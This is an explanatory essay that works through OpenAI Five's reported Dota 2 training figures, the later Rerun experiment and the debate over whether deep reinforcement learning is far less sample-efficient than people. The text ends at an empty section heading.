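# OpenAI Five's "180 years of games per day" and the argument that deep reinforcement learning is sample-inefficient

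## What OpenAI's figures count

OpenAI Five was a program that played the video game Dota 2. OpenAI chose the game because it seemed out of reach for the machine learning methods of the time, and in April 2019 the program beat the reigning world champions. It learned by playing against itself. OpenAI reported 180 years of this practice a day in June 2018, and about 45,000 years in total by April 2019. People now often cite both figures when arguing over whether deep reinforcement learning, the method behind OpenAI Five, needs far more experience than a person does. The figures are easy to misquote, and the larger one includes a good deal of play that proved unnecessary in a second attempt at the same task.

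In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one "hero", a character with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying a particular building in the enemy base, and sees only the parts of the map near its own units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's technical account of the project, gives the length of a typical game as about 45 minutes. The game runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame. Each of these decisions is one timestep, which covers 0.133 seconds of game time, so a typical game contains about 20,000 timesteps.

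Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to collect more reward, and "deep" RL does this with a neural network. OpenAI Five received reward for winning and for smaller things that human players also track, such as kills and gold. Its network was the policy, the function that turns observations into actions. A learner's prior is what it knows or assumes before it meets a task. OpenAI Five had almost no prior beyond what the engineers wrote into the rewards and into fixed rules for buying items, because its network started from random parameters and learned from no human games. In its first games, the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map.

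OpenAI Five trained by self-play, with 80% of its games against the latest version of itself and 20% against older ones. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), which describes an earlier program, explains that self-play is attractive because the training data improve as the player does.

The learning algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The current policy plays for a while, and PPO compares the results of its actions with the results predicted. It then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to favour the actions that did better than predicted, and repeats the process with the updated policy. Unlike model-based RL, PPO does not learn a model of the game to practise in. It also has little use for old games, because they record the choices of an outdated policy. When Berner and colleagues tried using each piece of data two or three times instead of about once, early training slowed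 by as much as a factor of two. They concluded that their algorithms were "sample inefficient".

Sample efficiency measures how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If it needs S samples, its efficiency at that level is 1/S, so a learner that needs half as many samples is twice as efficient. OpenAI's figures for years of play are attempts to measure S, and the result depends on what OpenAI counts as experience.

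### The two announcements

On June 25, 2018, OpenAI announced that OpenAI Five was playing 180 years of games against itself every day. It used 256 GPUs (the chips that do the neural network's calculations) and 128,000 CPU cores (ordinary processor cores, which ran the games). By then, the program had beaten several amateur teams and won games against a semi-professional one, under restrictions that included a fixed set of five heroes. In August it played two professional teams at The International 2018, the game's world championship, and lost both games.

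On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the winner of The International 2018, 2–0 in a best-of-three match, with games of 38 and 21 minutes. The program still supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Two days after the match, OpenAI reported that training the winning version had taken 800 petaflop/s-days of compute and about 45,000 years of self-play over ten months, up from about 10,000 years at The International.

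A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for one day. Berner and colleagues later gave figures of 770±50 petaflop/s-days at the time of the match and 820±50 when OpenAI switched the program off on April 22, both consistent with the rounded figure of 800. These figures cover only the GPUs that updated the network, which made up roughly 30% of the cost of the run. The CPUs that ran the games and the GPUs that chose the moves each accounted for about another 30%.

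OpenAI attributed the improvement since The International to eight times more training computation, but the years of play rose only four and a half times. This is probably mainly because the engineers doubled the size of the network's memory layer in late August 2018, which took the network from about 44 million parameters to 157 million. From then on, learning from each second of play took much more computation. The appropriate measure for discussing sample efficiency is therefore years of play rather than petaflop/s-days.

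### How 180 years fit into a day

"Years of play" means the total game time across all games running in parallel. Berner and colleagues report that the training games ran at about half real-time speed, because the machines could then run slightly more than twice as many games at once. If each of the 128,000 cores ran one game at that speed, together they would produce 64,000 days of game time per day, or about 175 years.

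That is close to OpenAI's 180, but it is only a consistency check, because the half-speed figure comes from the 2019 paper, which describes a later system, and one game per core is an assumption. Still, the match is close enough to show that the 180 years came from a huge number of slow games. At 45 minutes a game, 180 years is about 2.1 million games a day, each of which would have taken around an hour and a half to run. On these assumptions, each core played at most half a day of Dota per day.

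Tens of thousands of copies of one policy played at the same time, and the training system pooled their experience, so the total accumulated some 65,000 times faster than real time. Several press reports instead gave the impression that the play itself was sped up. The Verge's *AI bots trained for 180 years a day to beat humans* described the bots as playing "at an accelerated rate", and HotHardware's *OpenAI Bots Are Decimating Human Players With Ninja-Like Precision In Dota 2* repeated the phrase. Gershgorn (2018), in *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team*, wrote that the hardware let the researchers speed up the gameplay.

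A high number of years per day is not much of an achievement in itself. OpenAI's 2017 program, which played a much simpler one-against-one version of Dota 2, collected about 300 years of games a day on 60,000 cores, compared with OpenAI Five's 180.

### Common slips

Some retellings make the simple mistake of omitting "a day", giving OpenAI Five 180 years of practice in total when that was the amount for one day. Gershgorn reported when OpenAI announced the system that one version had already trained for four weeks, which at 180 years a day is more than 5,000 years.

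OpenAI also gave a figure of 900 years per day, which counts the 180 years separately for each of the five heroes on a team. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* reported it as the total "for all five bots", which is correct but can lead readers to treat 900 as the true number and 180 as one bot's share. Both figures cover the same games. A 45-minute game produces 45 minutes of game time, or three hours and 45 minutes when each of the five heroes is counted separately. A human player, who controls one hero, would also log 45 minutes. The 180 is therefore the natural figure for comparisons with people's hours of play, such as the 100 human lifetimes of experience a day that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described to The Verge.

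Gershgorn described 256 GPUs "with 128,000 processing cores", as if the cores were part of the GPUs. The cores were CPU cores on separate machines that ran Dota 2, while the GPUs did the network's calculations. The number of CPU cores determined how many years of play OpenAI Five could get through in a day. HotHardware made a smaller mistake by reporting 128,000 CPUs instead of 128,000 cores, since one CPU usually contains many cores.

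The 45,000 years of games come from the training run that led to the victory over OG. That run started on June 30, 2018, so the figure excludes games played by earlier versions. The June 2018 post described the system as it stood on June 6, so its hardware figures don't apply to this run. Over ten months, the run used 480 to 1,536 GPUs to update the network, another 500 to 1,440 to choose moves, and 80,000 to 172,800 CPUs (almost certainly cores again) to play the games. Because the hardware varied, multiplying 180 by the number of days doesn't give the total.

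### From the daily rate to 45,000 years

OpenAI gave an average of 250 years a day to go with the total, and at first sight the two disagree. From June 30, 2018 to the match against OG is 287 days, and 45,000 years spread over 287 days is only 157 a day. The paper supplies the missing piece. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days within those ten months, because the engineers repeatedly restarted the run or went back to an earlier state. Divide 45,000 by 180 and the answer is exactly 250. (That the number 180 turns up again here, as days this time, is a coincidence.)

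The average of 250 years a day is slightly more than even the largest pool of cores should have produced. If each core ran one game at half speed, 128,000 cores would produce 175 years a day, and the peak of 172,800 would produce about 237. The machines may have run the games somewhat faster than that, or run more than one per core. The 2019 total may also count something other than time on the game clock. OpenAI's second training run helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations.

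### Rerun

OpenAI Five accumulated its 45,000 years of play while engineers were still changing it. They made more than twenty changes, which included enlarging its network, giving it new observations and actions, adding heroes and items, and moving it to new versions of Dota 2 as the game's publisher released them. Each time, they carried the trained network over by a procedure they called surgery. In the simplest case, they added new connections with a weight of zero, so that the altered network at first played exactly as the old one had and then learned to use the additions. This saved them from restarting training every two weeks. It also meant that much of the program's practice was on versions of the game and of the network that were later replaced.

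To find out how surgery had helped and hurt training, OpenAI trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch after the OG match, using the final code, network and game version throughout. The run lasted from May 18 to July 12, 2019 (one passage in Berner and colleagues' paper says June 12, which does not fit the stated length of two months) and used 150±5 petaflop/s-days, compared with 770 for OpenAI Five. By the end, Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when OpenAI stopped it, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill.

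The paper gives Rerun's cost in computation but not in years of play. What follows is the author's own arithmetic from the published settings, and OpenAI has not endorsed it. Rerun went through about 56,000 versions of its network. Each version took 32 update steps and each step used 983,040 timesteps of 0.133 seconds:

56,000 × 32 × 983,040 × 0.133 s ≈ 2.34 × 10^11 s ≈ 7,400 years.

A timestep in this count covers one team's five heroes. When the latest policy plays itself, both teams can supply training data, so one minute on the game clock yields two minutes of experience. If Rerun's batches contained both teams' data, its games lasted about half the counted time in total, some 3,700 years. The hardware figures give a similar estimate, since 51,200 CPUs running one game each at half speed for 55 days would produce about 3,900 years of play.

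The 7,400 figure is probably the one to compare with OpenAI's 45,000. By that count, Rerun played roughly 50 years of experience per petaflop/s-day. After The International, OpenAI Five had a network of nearly the same size, and by OpenAI's figures it added 35,000 years for about 700 petaflop/s-days, which is also 50 years per petaflop/s-day. The halved figure for Rerun would give 25. So OpenAI's 2019 total also seems to count the two teams separately, which would mean the games lasted something like 22,000 years on the game clock. That would also explain the odd daily average, since the CPUs could easily have run 22,000 years of games in 180 days. The inputs are round numbers and the inference could be wrong, but there is a real possibility that the headline figure is twice the time on the game clock.

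The ratio between the runs should hold under any counting method that treats both the same way. Rerun needed about a sixth of OpenAI Five's experience to become the better player, and less than that to draw level. On TrueSkill, which rates players from the results of their games, the version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions, OG, scored 254. Rerun scored 245 after 43,000 versions and 258 after 54,000, so it passed 254 at some point between 5,700 and 7,200 years of experience.

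For sample efficiency in the strict sense, Rerun supplies the better S, because it measures the experience this algorithm needed to reach this skill in a fixed game, without the first run's detours. Its 7,400 years leaves out the experience used to discover how to do it. Rerun's settings came out of the first run's long series of trials, and Berner and colleagues are clear that they could not have trained it without those lessons. But the figure also includes extra play, because OpenAI was trying to save time rather than samples and used very large batches to shorten training.

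## The case that the figures show a large gap between machines and people

The argument from OpenAI's figures to a verdict on deep RL is short, and people who use it rarely write out all of it. In full it goes roughly like this:

Premise 1: OpenAI Five needed about 45,000 years of play to reach the level of the world champions.

Premise 2: A person needs something like 12,000 to 20,000 hours of play to become a professional.

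Premise 3: If two learners reach the same skill, the one that needed less experience is more sample-efficient.

Premise 4: OpenAI Five is a fair example of the deep RL of its time.

Conclusion: Deep RL was thousands of times less sample-efficient than people.

The evidence is much weaker for a separate claim that critics often add, that the program's skill was shallow because people soon learned to beat it.

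### The arithmetic

For the human side of the comparison, OpenAI's Greg Brockman assumed in a June 2018 interview with The Verge that becoming a professional takes 12,000 to 20,000 hours of practice. This range was a rough assumption, not a measurement. BGR's *AI Bots From A Lab Backed By Elon Musk* reported the lower figure, and PCGamesInsider.biz reported the upper one. Below, a "career" means this amount of practice.

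| Play | Years | Million hours | Careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day of training, June 2018 | 180 | 1.58 | 80–130 |
| OpenAI Five, up to the match against OG | 45,000 | 394 | 20,000–33,000 |
| Rerun | 7,400 | 65 | 3,200–5,400 |

Brockman's "100 human lifetimes of experience every single day" comes from the top row. He used "lifetime" to mean the practice behind a professional career. In the ordinary sense, 180 years is only two or three lifetimes.

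Several adjustments would shrink the multiples, but it is hard to close the gap with them. The totals for the two training runs probably count each team's play separately, in which case measuring time on the game clock would halve them. World champions have presumably practised for longer than it takes to turn professional, which might halve the multiples again. A person also comes to the game with years of other experience. But a 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, and even if all of them counted as Dota practice, Rerun's total would be more than 500 times larger.

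The gap was there from the start of training. Brockman said the program began to pick up basic skills after a couple of hours. At 180 years a day, two hours of training is 15 years of play, or about 130,000 hours. By his estimate, a person could have become a professional at least six times over in that time.

### What people made of the numbers

Most of the press used the figures to convey scale. Revell, in *AI trained on 3500 years of games finally beats humans*, compared the program's thousands of years of play with the 10,000 hours that supposedly make an expert, a ratio of about 3,000 to one. The Register said that the program's play in a single day added up to far more than any human lifetime.

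In a Reddit comment on the June 2018 announcement, the pseudonymous writer gwern wrote that the sample efficiency of the algorithm, PPO, looked "horrible", but that the method worked with so much computation. For gwern, the most interesting result was that PPO could learn long-range planning without tree search, given enough brute force.

Gwern also estimated the amount of play and its cost. Brockman had said that training took 19 days, from which gwern estimated about 3,240 years of play and a cost of $1.1 million. (At 180 years a day, 19 days comes to 3,420 years, so the estimate may have two digits transposed.) The cost is based on a Google employee's estimate that the machines would rent for about $2,500 an hour. On those numbers, an hour of Dota cost OpenAI about four cents, so it had little reason to economise on play. Gwern's worry about safety was about speed, because a program that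 learns little from each game can still improve quickly in calendar time if it plays enough games at once.

OpenAI conceded much of the case. In its post after the match against OG, OpenAI (2019) wrote that the power of current RL algorithms came "at the cost of massive amounts of experience", which could be impractical outside a game or simulation. It called reducing that amount a next challenge for the field.

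François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, used the figures in a broader argument about intelligence. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and learning it takes general ability. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that this inference fails for machines. Engineers can give a program skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more training data, but neither makes the program better at learning something new.

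Chollet describes a lookup table that stores many situations from a game, each with a suitable action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. With unlimited data, it could master any video game, but it would be useless for anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account how much those tasks differ from what the system and its developers have encountered before. By that definition, OpenAI Five's victory after 45,000 years of play is poor evidence of intelligence.

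OpenAI Five must have carried lessons over from one line-up to another, so it can't have been a literal lookup table. Its 17 heroes allow about 4.9 million different pairings of two five-hero teams. At 45 minutes a game, Rerun played between 43 and 86 million games, which is only 9 to 18 per pairing, and no two games unfold alike. But because every line-up came from the same 17 heroes on the same map, this transfer between line-ups fits what Chollet calls "local generalization", which means handling new cases from a range that the training data cover densely.

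A looser version of the memorisation idea also circulated in 2018 as open speculation. The idea was that Dota 2 might have only a few thousand realistic strategies, few enough for a program with this much computation to learn one at a time. The number of line-ups doesn't rule that out.

The answering voice in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, questions his definition. It doubts that intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. The argument about sample efficiency depends on neither claim, because it concerns only how much play each learner needed.

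### Did people soon learn to beat it?

Chollet also calls OpenAI Five "very brittle", saying that players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release. That release, OpenAI Five Arena, let anyone play against the program online from April 18 to 21, 2019. Chollet gives the number of heroes as 16, but it was 17.

Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games there against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in a total of 42 games. Its 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, in some cases as soon as they saw the heroes. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

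So people in general did not learn to beat OpenAI Five. Chollet's claim is narrower and could still be true of a few teams. If 29 teams won 42 games, at least 13 of the wins came from teams that had already won once. The published totals don't show how often each team tried. According to *Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords*, Brockman told VentureBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-programmed bots suffer from, but there could still have been an exploit that took skill to carry out.

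The Arena was also a weak test of whether people could adapt. Teams played little more than two games each on average, and OpenAI retired the program right afterwards. The evidence from its matches against professionals is mixed. In August 2018 Team Secret lost to OpenAI Five in 17 minutes, then won the next two games the same day, which looks like fast human learning, though three games are very little evidence. But from October 2018 on, OpenAI Five won all twelve of the games against professional teams that Berner and colleagues list.

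The claim better fits OpenAI's earlier program for one-on-one games. OpenAI (2018) recalled that a test player consistently beat that program until the engineers varied its training games more. Some retellings may have confused the two programs. Either way, critics would do better to drop the point, since a program can need far too much practice and still be very hard to beat.

### Why it needed so much play

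OpenAI Five started from random parameters, so it had to learn by trial and error even that walking towards the enemy base was worthwhile. According to OpenAI, after several hours of training heroes began to spread out along the map's main paths and collect gold, and after several days they consistently followed basic human strategies. At 180 years of play a day, several days of training amounts to more than 500 years of play.

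The reward was also noisy. The result of a game is weak evidence about any one of the thousands of actions in it, because a hero can make a mistake and still win. PPO therefore averages over a great deal of play before each small change to the network. Each of Rerun's updates used about 36 hours of play. At that rate, the 12,000 to 20,000 hours that Brockman attributed to a human professional would be enough for only 330 to 550 updates, while Rerun made about 1.8 million.

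Some of this was due to OpenAI's very large batches. Berner and colleagues compared batch sizes in early training and found that a batch eight times larger reached the same skill in about 2.5 times fewer updates, so it used roughly three times as much play. If the same saving held throughout training, smaller batches would have cut Rerun's total to a little over 2,000 years, which is still more than a thousand careers. They suspected that large batches waste less play later in training, so the saving may have been smaller.

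PPO's inability to make much use of old games was a more basic problem. Berner and colleagues tested it in small runs, each covering about a week of early training with an eighth of Rerun's batch size. They cut the number of machines playing games while the rest of the system trained at the same pace, so the network had to go over the same play more often. As the earlier result showed, using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of training. With an eighth of the machines, the program may never have become competent at all. It levelled off at a TrueSkill rating below 75, while a simple scripted bot that can beat beginners but not amateurs scores about 105. (Berner and colleagues describe this as using each sample eight times, but the measured figure was about 6.3.)

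When the network uses each sample twice, each update requires only half as much new play. If training then takes twice as many updates, the total amount of play is about the same, so sample efficiency has not halved even though training is half as fast. Reusing data therefore took extra computation and saved OpenAI little or no experience. Part of the slowdown may have come from a lack of variety, since fewer machines also meant fewer different games in progress. In the best run of the set, by contrast, the machines produced about twice as much play as the network could use, and much of it was wasted.

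In another set of runs, Berner and colleagues tested the effect of old data by holding it in a queue before the network could learn from it. A delay of about eight versions of the network, only a few minutes in a project that lasted months, slowed training markedly. In an early design, machines had sent their data only at the end of each game, when it could be several hours old. Updates based on this data were "often useless or destructive". The final system sent data after every 34 seconds of play.

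gwern had guessed at this problem in June 2018, and suggested correcting for the fact that an older policy had produced the data. Berner and colleagues, too, thought that methods more tolerant of old data might help, but left them for future work. The contrast with people is stark here. A player can learn from a game that took place last month, or from a recording of someone else's.

### Help that the years of play leave out

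The comparison so far counts only time spent playing. OpenAI's engineers also gave the program a good deal that a human player has to work out. Without it the program would presumably have needed more practice, so in this respect the multiples understate the gap.

The rewards for things like kills and gold mattered most. When OpenAI trained its one-against-one program with a reward only for winning, training was about ten times slower and the program reached only the level of semi-professionals. Berner and colleagues ran a similar small-scale test on the full five-against-five game. The program still learned to beat the scripted bot consistently, but training was much less sample-efficient.

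Besides buying items, the fixed rules chose which items to keep ready for use, set the order in which a hero's abilities improved, and controlled the courier, a unit that delivers items. The engineers varied the purchases during training so that the program would get used to different opponents. They based the variations on statistics of what people buy, which were the only data from human games in the system. They also adjusted the training games to make some lessons easier to learn. Roshan, a powerful monster that belongs to neither team, killed the program's heroes so reliably early on that the program would have learned never to go near it. The engineers gave Roshan random amounts of health, so that in some games it was easy to kill.

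OpenAI Five also did not have to learn to interpret images, because it received the state of the game as about 16,000 numbers, updated at every timestep. People look at a screen and have to click to find some of the same information. OpenAI wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and producing images for every training game would have required many times more computation.

Finally, the program played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items that let a player control several units at once. It is unclear how much more play the full game would have required. In a small test of early training, a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%. But when OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, the program reached only about the 95th percentile of human players with the new ones, and it was improving too slowly to reach professional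 level with them in time for the match against OG.

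## The case that the comparison misleads

The usual replies to this argument don't dispute its arithmetic. One is that a professional's 12,000 to 20,000 hours omit most of the experience the professional has learned from. Another is that OpenAI Five played for 45,000 years because play was easy to generate, so the total is a poor guide to how much it needed. A third is that critics have missed the important result, which is that a standard algorithm learned the game at all. The first reply has the strongest experimental support, though the experiments cover games far simpler than Dota 2.

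### People do not start from nothing

OpenAI Five began with random parameters, whereas a new human player already recognises a map, a weapon and an enemy, and expects the game to have a way to win. Knoche, writing on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about driving, arguing that people who seem to learn in thirty hours are really "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". Chollet would presumably agree that prior knowledge matters, since his definition of intelligence adjusts for it.

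Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a video game. Forty people finished a small platform game in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 inputs. The researchers then changed the graphics so that players could no longer recognise things like ladders and enemies by sight. Another forty people needed two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A deep RL agent with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

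For a larger game, in which the player has to take a key to a door, they recruited 120 people per version.

| What the graphics hid | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| What each object is | 4.3 |
| Which surfaces a player can stand on or climb | 4.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders looking alike | 7.6 |
| What each object is, and where the objects are | 7.7 |
| All of these | 20 |

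In the last version, players explored almost at random and died about 40 times on average, compared with about three in the original. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game.

The elevenfold slowdown was smaller than the gap between the players and the RL agent. At the smaller game's rate of about 3,000 inputs a minute, 20 minutes comes to 60,000 inputs. That is still some 65 times fewer than the agent used on the smaller game, and the larger one was too hard for RL agents. This doesn't prove that people have a better learning algorithm, because the players kept a lot of other knowledge, such as that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. When Dubey and colleagues rotated the original game or reversed its keys, the average time rose to about three minutes in each case.

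If people learn quickly because of prior knowledge, a machine given that knowledge should learn quickly too. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* with an agent called EMPA. EMPA receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. It assumes that objects come in kinds, that some kinds move by themselves or chase others, and that when two objects touch, one of 14 types of event can happen, such as one object destroying the other.

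EMPA searches for the set of rules, θ, that best explains what it has observed. It scores each candidate by Bayes' rule, p(θ | play) ∝ p(play | θ) p(θ), and treats all candidates as equally likely at the start, so its prior favors some rules only by excluding others. That still leaves more than 10^37 possible games with ten kinds of object. EMPA then plans a route to a kind of object it hasn't touched yet, observes the result, and updates its rules. It also uses the rules to simulate possible moves until it finds a way to win.

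Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, all simpler than Atari games, and replaced the graphics with plain coloured blocks. They defined learning efficiency as

(levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken).

EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN, a standard deep RL algorithm, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player has to push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while Double DQN took 250,000 steps to finish two and had not finished the other three after a million.

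This is strong evidence that the right assumptions can let a machine learn a simple game at human speed, but weaker evidence that prior knowledge accounts for the whole gap. When the researchers made EMPA explore at random, it failed about as often as Double DQN, although it still had its assumptions about objects. So the knowledge helped only an algorithm that could plan with it. EMPA's assumptions also fitted these games unusually well, because it describes rules in the language their designers used to write them. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work with a looser fit. Dota 2, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of game logic, would be a severe test of that.

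Counting hours of practice also leaves out what people learn from one another. In 2018, OpenAI Five often gave up its own safest part of the map to control the enemy's. OpenAI reported that Blitz, a professional Dota commentator, had learned this tactic only after eight years of play, when a professional team told him about it. Such teams can draw on an enormous amount of other people's play. According to Berner and colleagues, Dota 2 averaged 500,000 to 1,000,000 players online at any moment between 2013 and 2019, which is at least 500,000 player-years every year. If we count each hero separately, OpenAI Five's whole training comes to 225,000 or 450,000 player-years, depending on whether the 45,000 years already count both teams. But learning a tactic from one conversation is very efficient, and critics can fairly count this as part of the gap between people and OpenAI Five.

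### The genome, the senses and new heroes

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Patel (2026) disputes the claim that evolution gave humans prior experience equivalent to training, arguing that the genome is too small to store a trained network. Patel puts the genome at about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the largest AI models take up terabytes. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page from Wellesley College, gives the genome's raw content as only about 700 megabytes, which is closer to the truth because each of the roughly 3 billion base pairs carries two bits.

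The objection works against the largest models, but less well against OpenAI Five, whose 159 million parameters would fit into about 320 megabytes at two bytes each. Useful priors can also be much smaller than a network, as EMPA's are. Patel accepts that evolution probably found good settings and goals for learning. The main problem with applying the objection to Dota players is that it covers only what people are born with, and a 20-year-old learned about maps, weapons and other video games after birth.

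The other version counts everything a person has seen and heard since birth as training data. Patel replies that blind and deaf people receive much less of it and are just as intelligent. If so, the quantity of sensory data can't explain why people learn quickly, and we shouldn't count every image a Dota player has seen as training data. But blind and deaf people also spend years handling objects, pursuing goals and dealing with other people, so Patel's point doesn't show that someone without such experience could become a professional in 12,000 hours.

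Patel's driving example is harder to answer. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars, even when the teenager's 16 years of earlier life are counted. Counting earlier life in Dota too, Rerun's training still amounts to more than 500 times the hours a 20-year-old has been awake.

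OpenAI Five's trouble with new heroes is a rough test of whether a lot of earlier experience is enough to make learning fast. The program had already played about 10,000 years of Dota when OpenAI began adding new heroes, but after several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, it still played the new ones below professional level. At 250 years a day, three weeks would be more than 5,000 years of play. OpenAI had not investigated the cause, but suggested that the network might be too small, or that the new heroes needed better-matched opponents or more time to catch up. Still, even divided among 25 heroes, 5,000 years is far more play than any person could need to learn a new one.

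### Play was cheap

OpenAI wanted a strong player soon and had little reason to limit the amount of gameplay, which gwern estimates cost about four cents an hour. It did not try to find the minimum that deep RL needed, so the totals are upper limits. Early in the project, OpenAI considered Q-learning, which can learn from old games, but PPO was the first algorithm to show progress.

The very large batches give some idea of how much extra play OpenAI used to save time. Batches of Rerun's size, about 983,000 timesteps, made early training about 2.5 times faster than batches an eighth as large, but required about 3.2 times as much play (8 ÷ 2.5). Berner and colleagues estimate that Rerun would have taken five months instead of two with the smaller batches.

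McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explain why the extra play bought so little. Averaging over more play makes each update less noisy, but once the noise is low, more play hardly improves the update. Suppose that S_min is the least play that could reach a given skill, with very small batches. Their equations imply that a run with batch size B needs about

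S = S_min × (1 + B ÷ B_crit),

where B_crit, the critical batch size, is the size at which a run uses twice the minimum. The 2.5-fold speedup then implies a B_crit of about 270,000 timesteps, so batches of Rerun's size used about 4.7 times the minimum. If that held for the whole run, the most frugal possible Rerun would still have needed about 1,600 years of play, or 700 to 1,200 professional careers.

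It probably didn't hold for the whole run, because the 2.5-fold speedup comes from early training. Berner and colleagues also didn't tune the learning rate separately for each batch size. McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size typically grows tenfold or more during training. For the full game of Dota 2, they used noise measurements to estimate a critical batch size of at least 10 million observations. Even if that figure counts the five heroes separately, it equals 2 million timesteps, and at that critical batch size Rerun would have used only 1.5 times the minimum amount of data.

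Part of the total was therefore a choice, but large batches increased it by a factor of a few at most. Even if we divide Rerun's total by the full 3.2 and count every waking hour of a 20-year-old's life as Dota practice, Rerun had about 170 times as much experience as the 20-year-old, or about 90 times if its total counts the two teams separately. A different algorithm might have reduced the total much more, but the critics' conclusion was about the deep RL of the time.

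### Tasks without a simulator

OpenAI could generate so much play only because it could run the game on its own computers. It conceded that so much experience can be "impractical outside of a game", but added that the limitation might be less serious than it sounds, citing its robot hand.

OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) describes how a robot hand learned to turn a block to show a chosen face. OpenAI used the same algorithm and training code as for OpenAI Five, and collected about 100 years of experience in 50 hours, all in simulation. The resulting policy then controlled a real hand without further training. The simulator was crude and couldn't model the soft rubber of the fingertips, for example, so OpenAI randomly varied the simulated physics to teach the policy to cope with a wide range of conditions. The real hand achieved a median of 13 successful rotations per trial with this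 variation, compared with zero without any.

The program needed only about 3 years of experience to learn the task in a simulation without the variation. The other 97 years went mostly on making it robust to unfamiliar physics. This supports OpenAI's reply, since easily generated experience made up for a poor simulator. But OpenAI also wrote that most problems of handling objects can't be modelled accurately enough for skills learned in simulation to transfer. MIT Technology Review's *An AI-driven robot hand spent a hundred years teaching itself to rotate* (2018) described the hand as "far too clumsy" for a factory or warehouse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI teaches a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's cube* gives a figure of 13,000 years for OpenAI's later work on solving the cube.

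When training experience is available, using a lot of it can still make economic sense. Patel, who thinks the gap in sample efficiency is enormous, points out that a company can spread the cost of training one AI system over billions of uses, which it can't do with a human trainee.

### A standard algorithm was enough

OpenAI had not expected PPO to be enough. Some Dota 2 strategies play out over an entire game, and OpenAI wrote that RL researchers, including its own, had generally believed that learning over such long horizons would require fundamental advances. One candidate was hierarchical RL, in which one part of a system sets intermediate goals and another works out how to reach them.

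OpenAI Five had no such division. It handled delayed rewards through a discount factor, γ, which gives a reward t timesteps away γ^t of its full weight. During training, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. At the higher value, a reward loses half its weight after about 2,300 timesteps, or five minutes. In the original PPO paper, the longest time for a reward to lose half its weight was half a second.

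Berner and colleagues later tested whether the program could learn from such distant rewards. They took a trained version and continued its training with different values of γ. It won more games as they lengthened the horizon, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes.

According to Axios' *A robot hand is a breakthrough for more capable AI* (2018), Jonas Schneider, OpenAI's head of robotics engineering, said that one algorithm could solve both Dota and the robot hand mainly because of the scale of training. Some outsiders drew a similar lesson. One machine learning researcher, who had credited AI's capabilities about equally to hardware and software, moved to roughly 60–40 in favour of hardware after the June 2018 announcement. The long horizon surprised this researcher most. The shift was modest and also rested on other results in which simple methods worked once they had enough computation.

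OpenAI qualified its claim about PPO by saying that the algorithm also needed a reasonable way of exploring. For example, at the start of each training game, the engineers assigned each hero at random to some of the map's main paths and penalised it for a while if it strayed. This help, along with the hand-built rewards and scripted purchases, makes the result weaker evidence of what PPO could do without such preparation.

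Critics can accept that scale achieved something unexpected and still object to the amount of play it required. gwern held both views in 2018. The two views conflict only if a critic claims that deep RL could never learn such a game, or if an enthusiast claims that the amount of play doesn't matter. Berner and colleagues expect their methods to solve any continuous, zero-sum game between two teams, provided that it can run in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies, which is the requirement critics object to.

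## Where the two sides part, and the evidence since 2019

Both sides can accept these numbers and still disagree about whether the need for so much play is a feature of deep RL in general or mostly of PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used. Research since 2019 has tested this fairly well on small games. It is harder to say whether language models have the same gap in sample efficiency, and people who agree that a gap exists have drawn very different forecasts from it.

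### PPO or all of deep RL?

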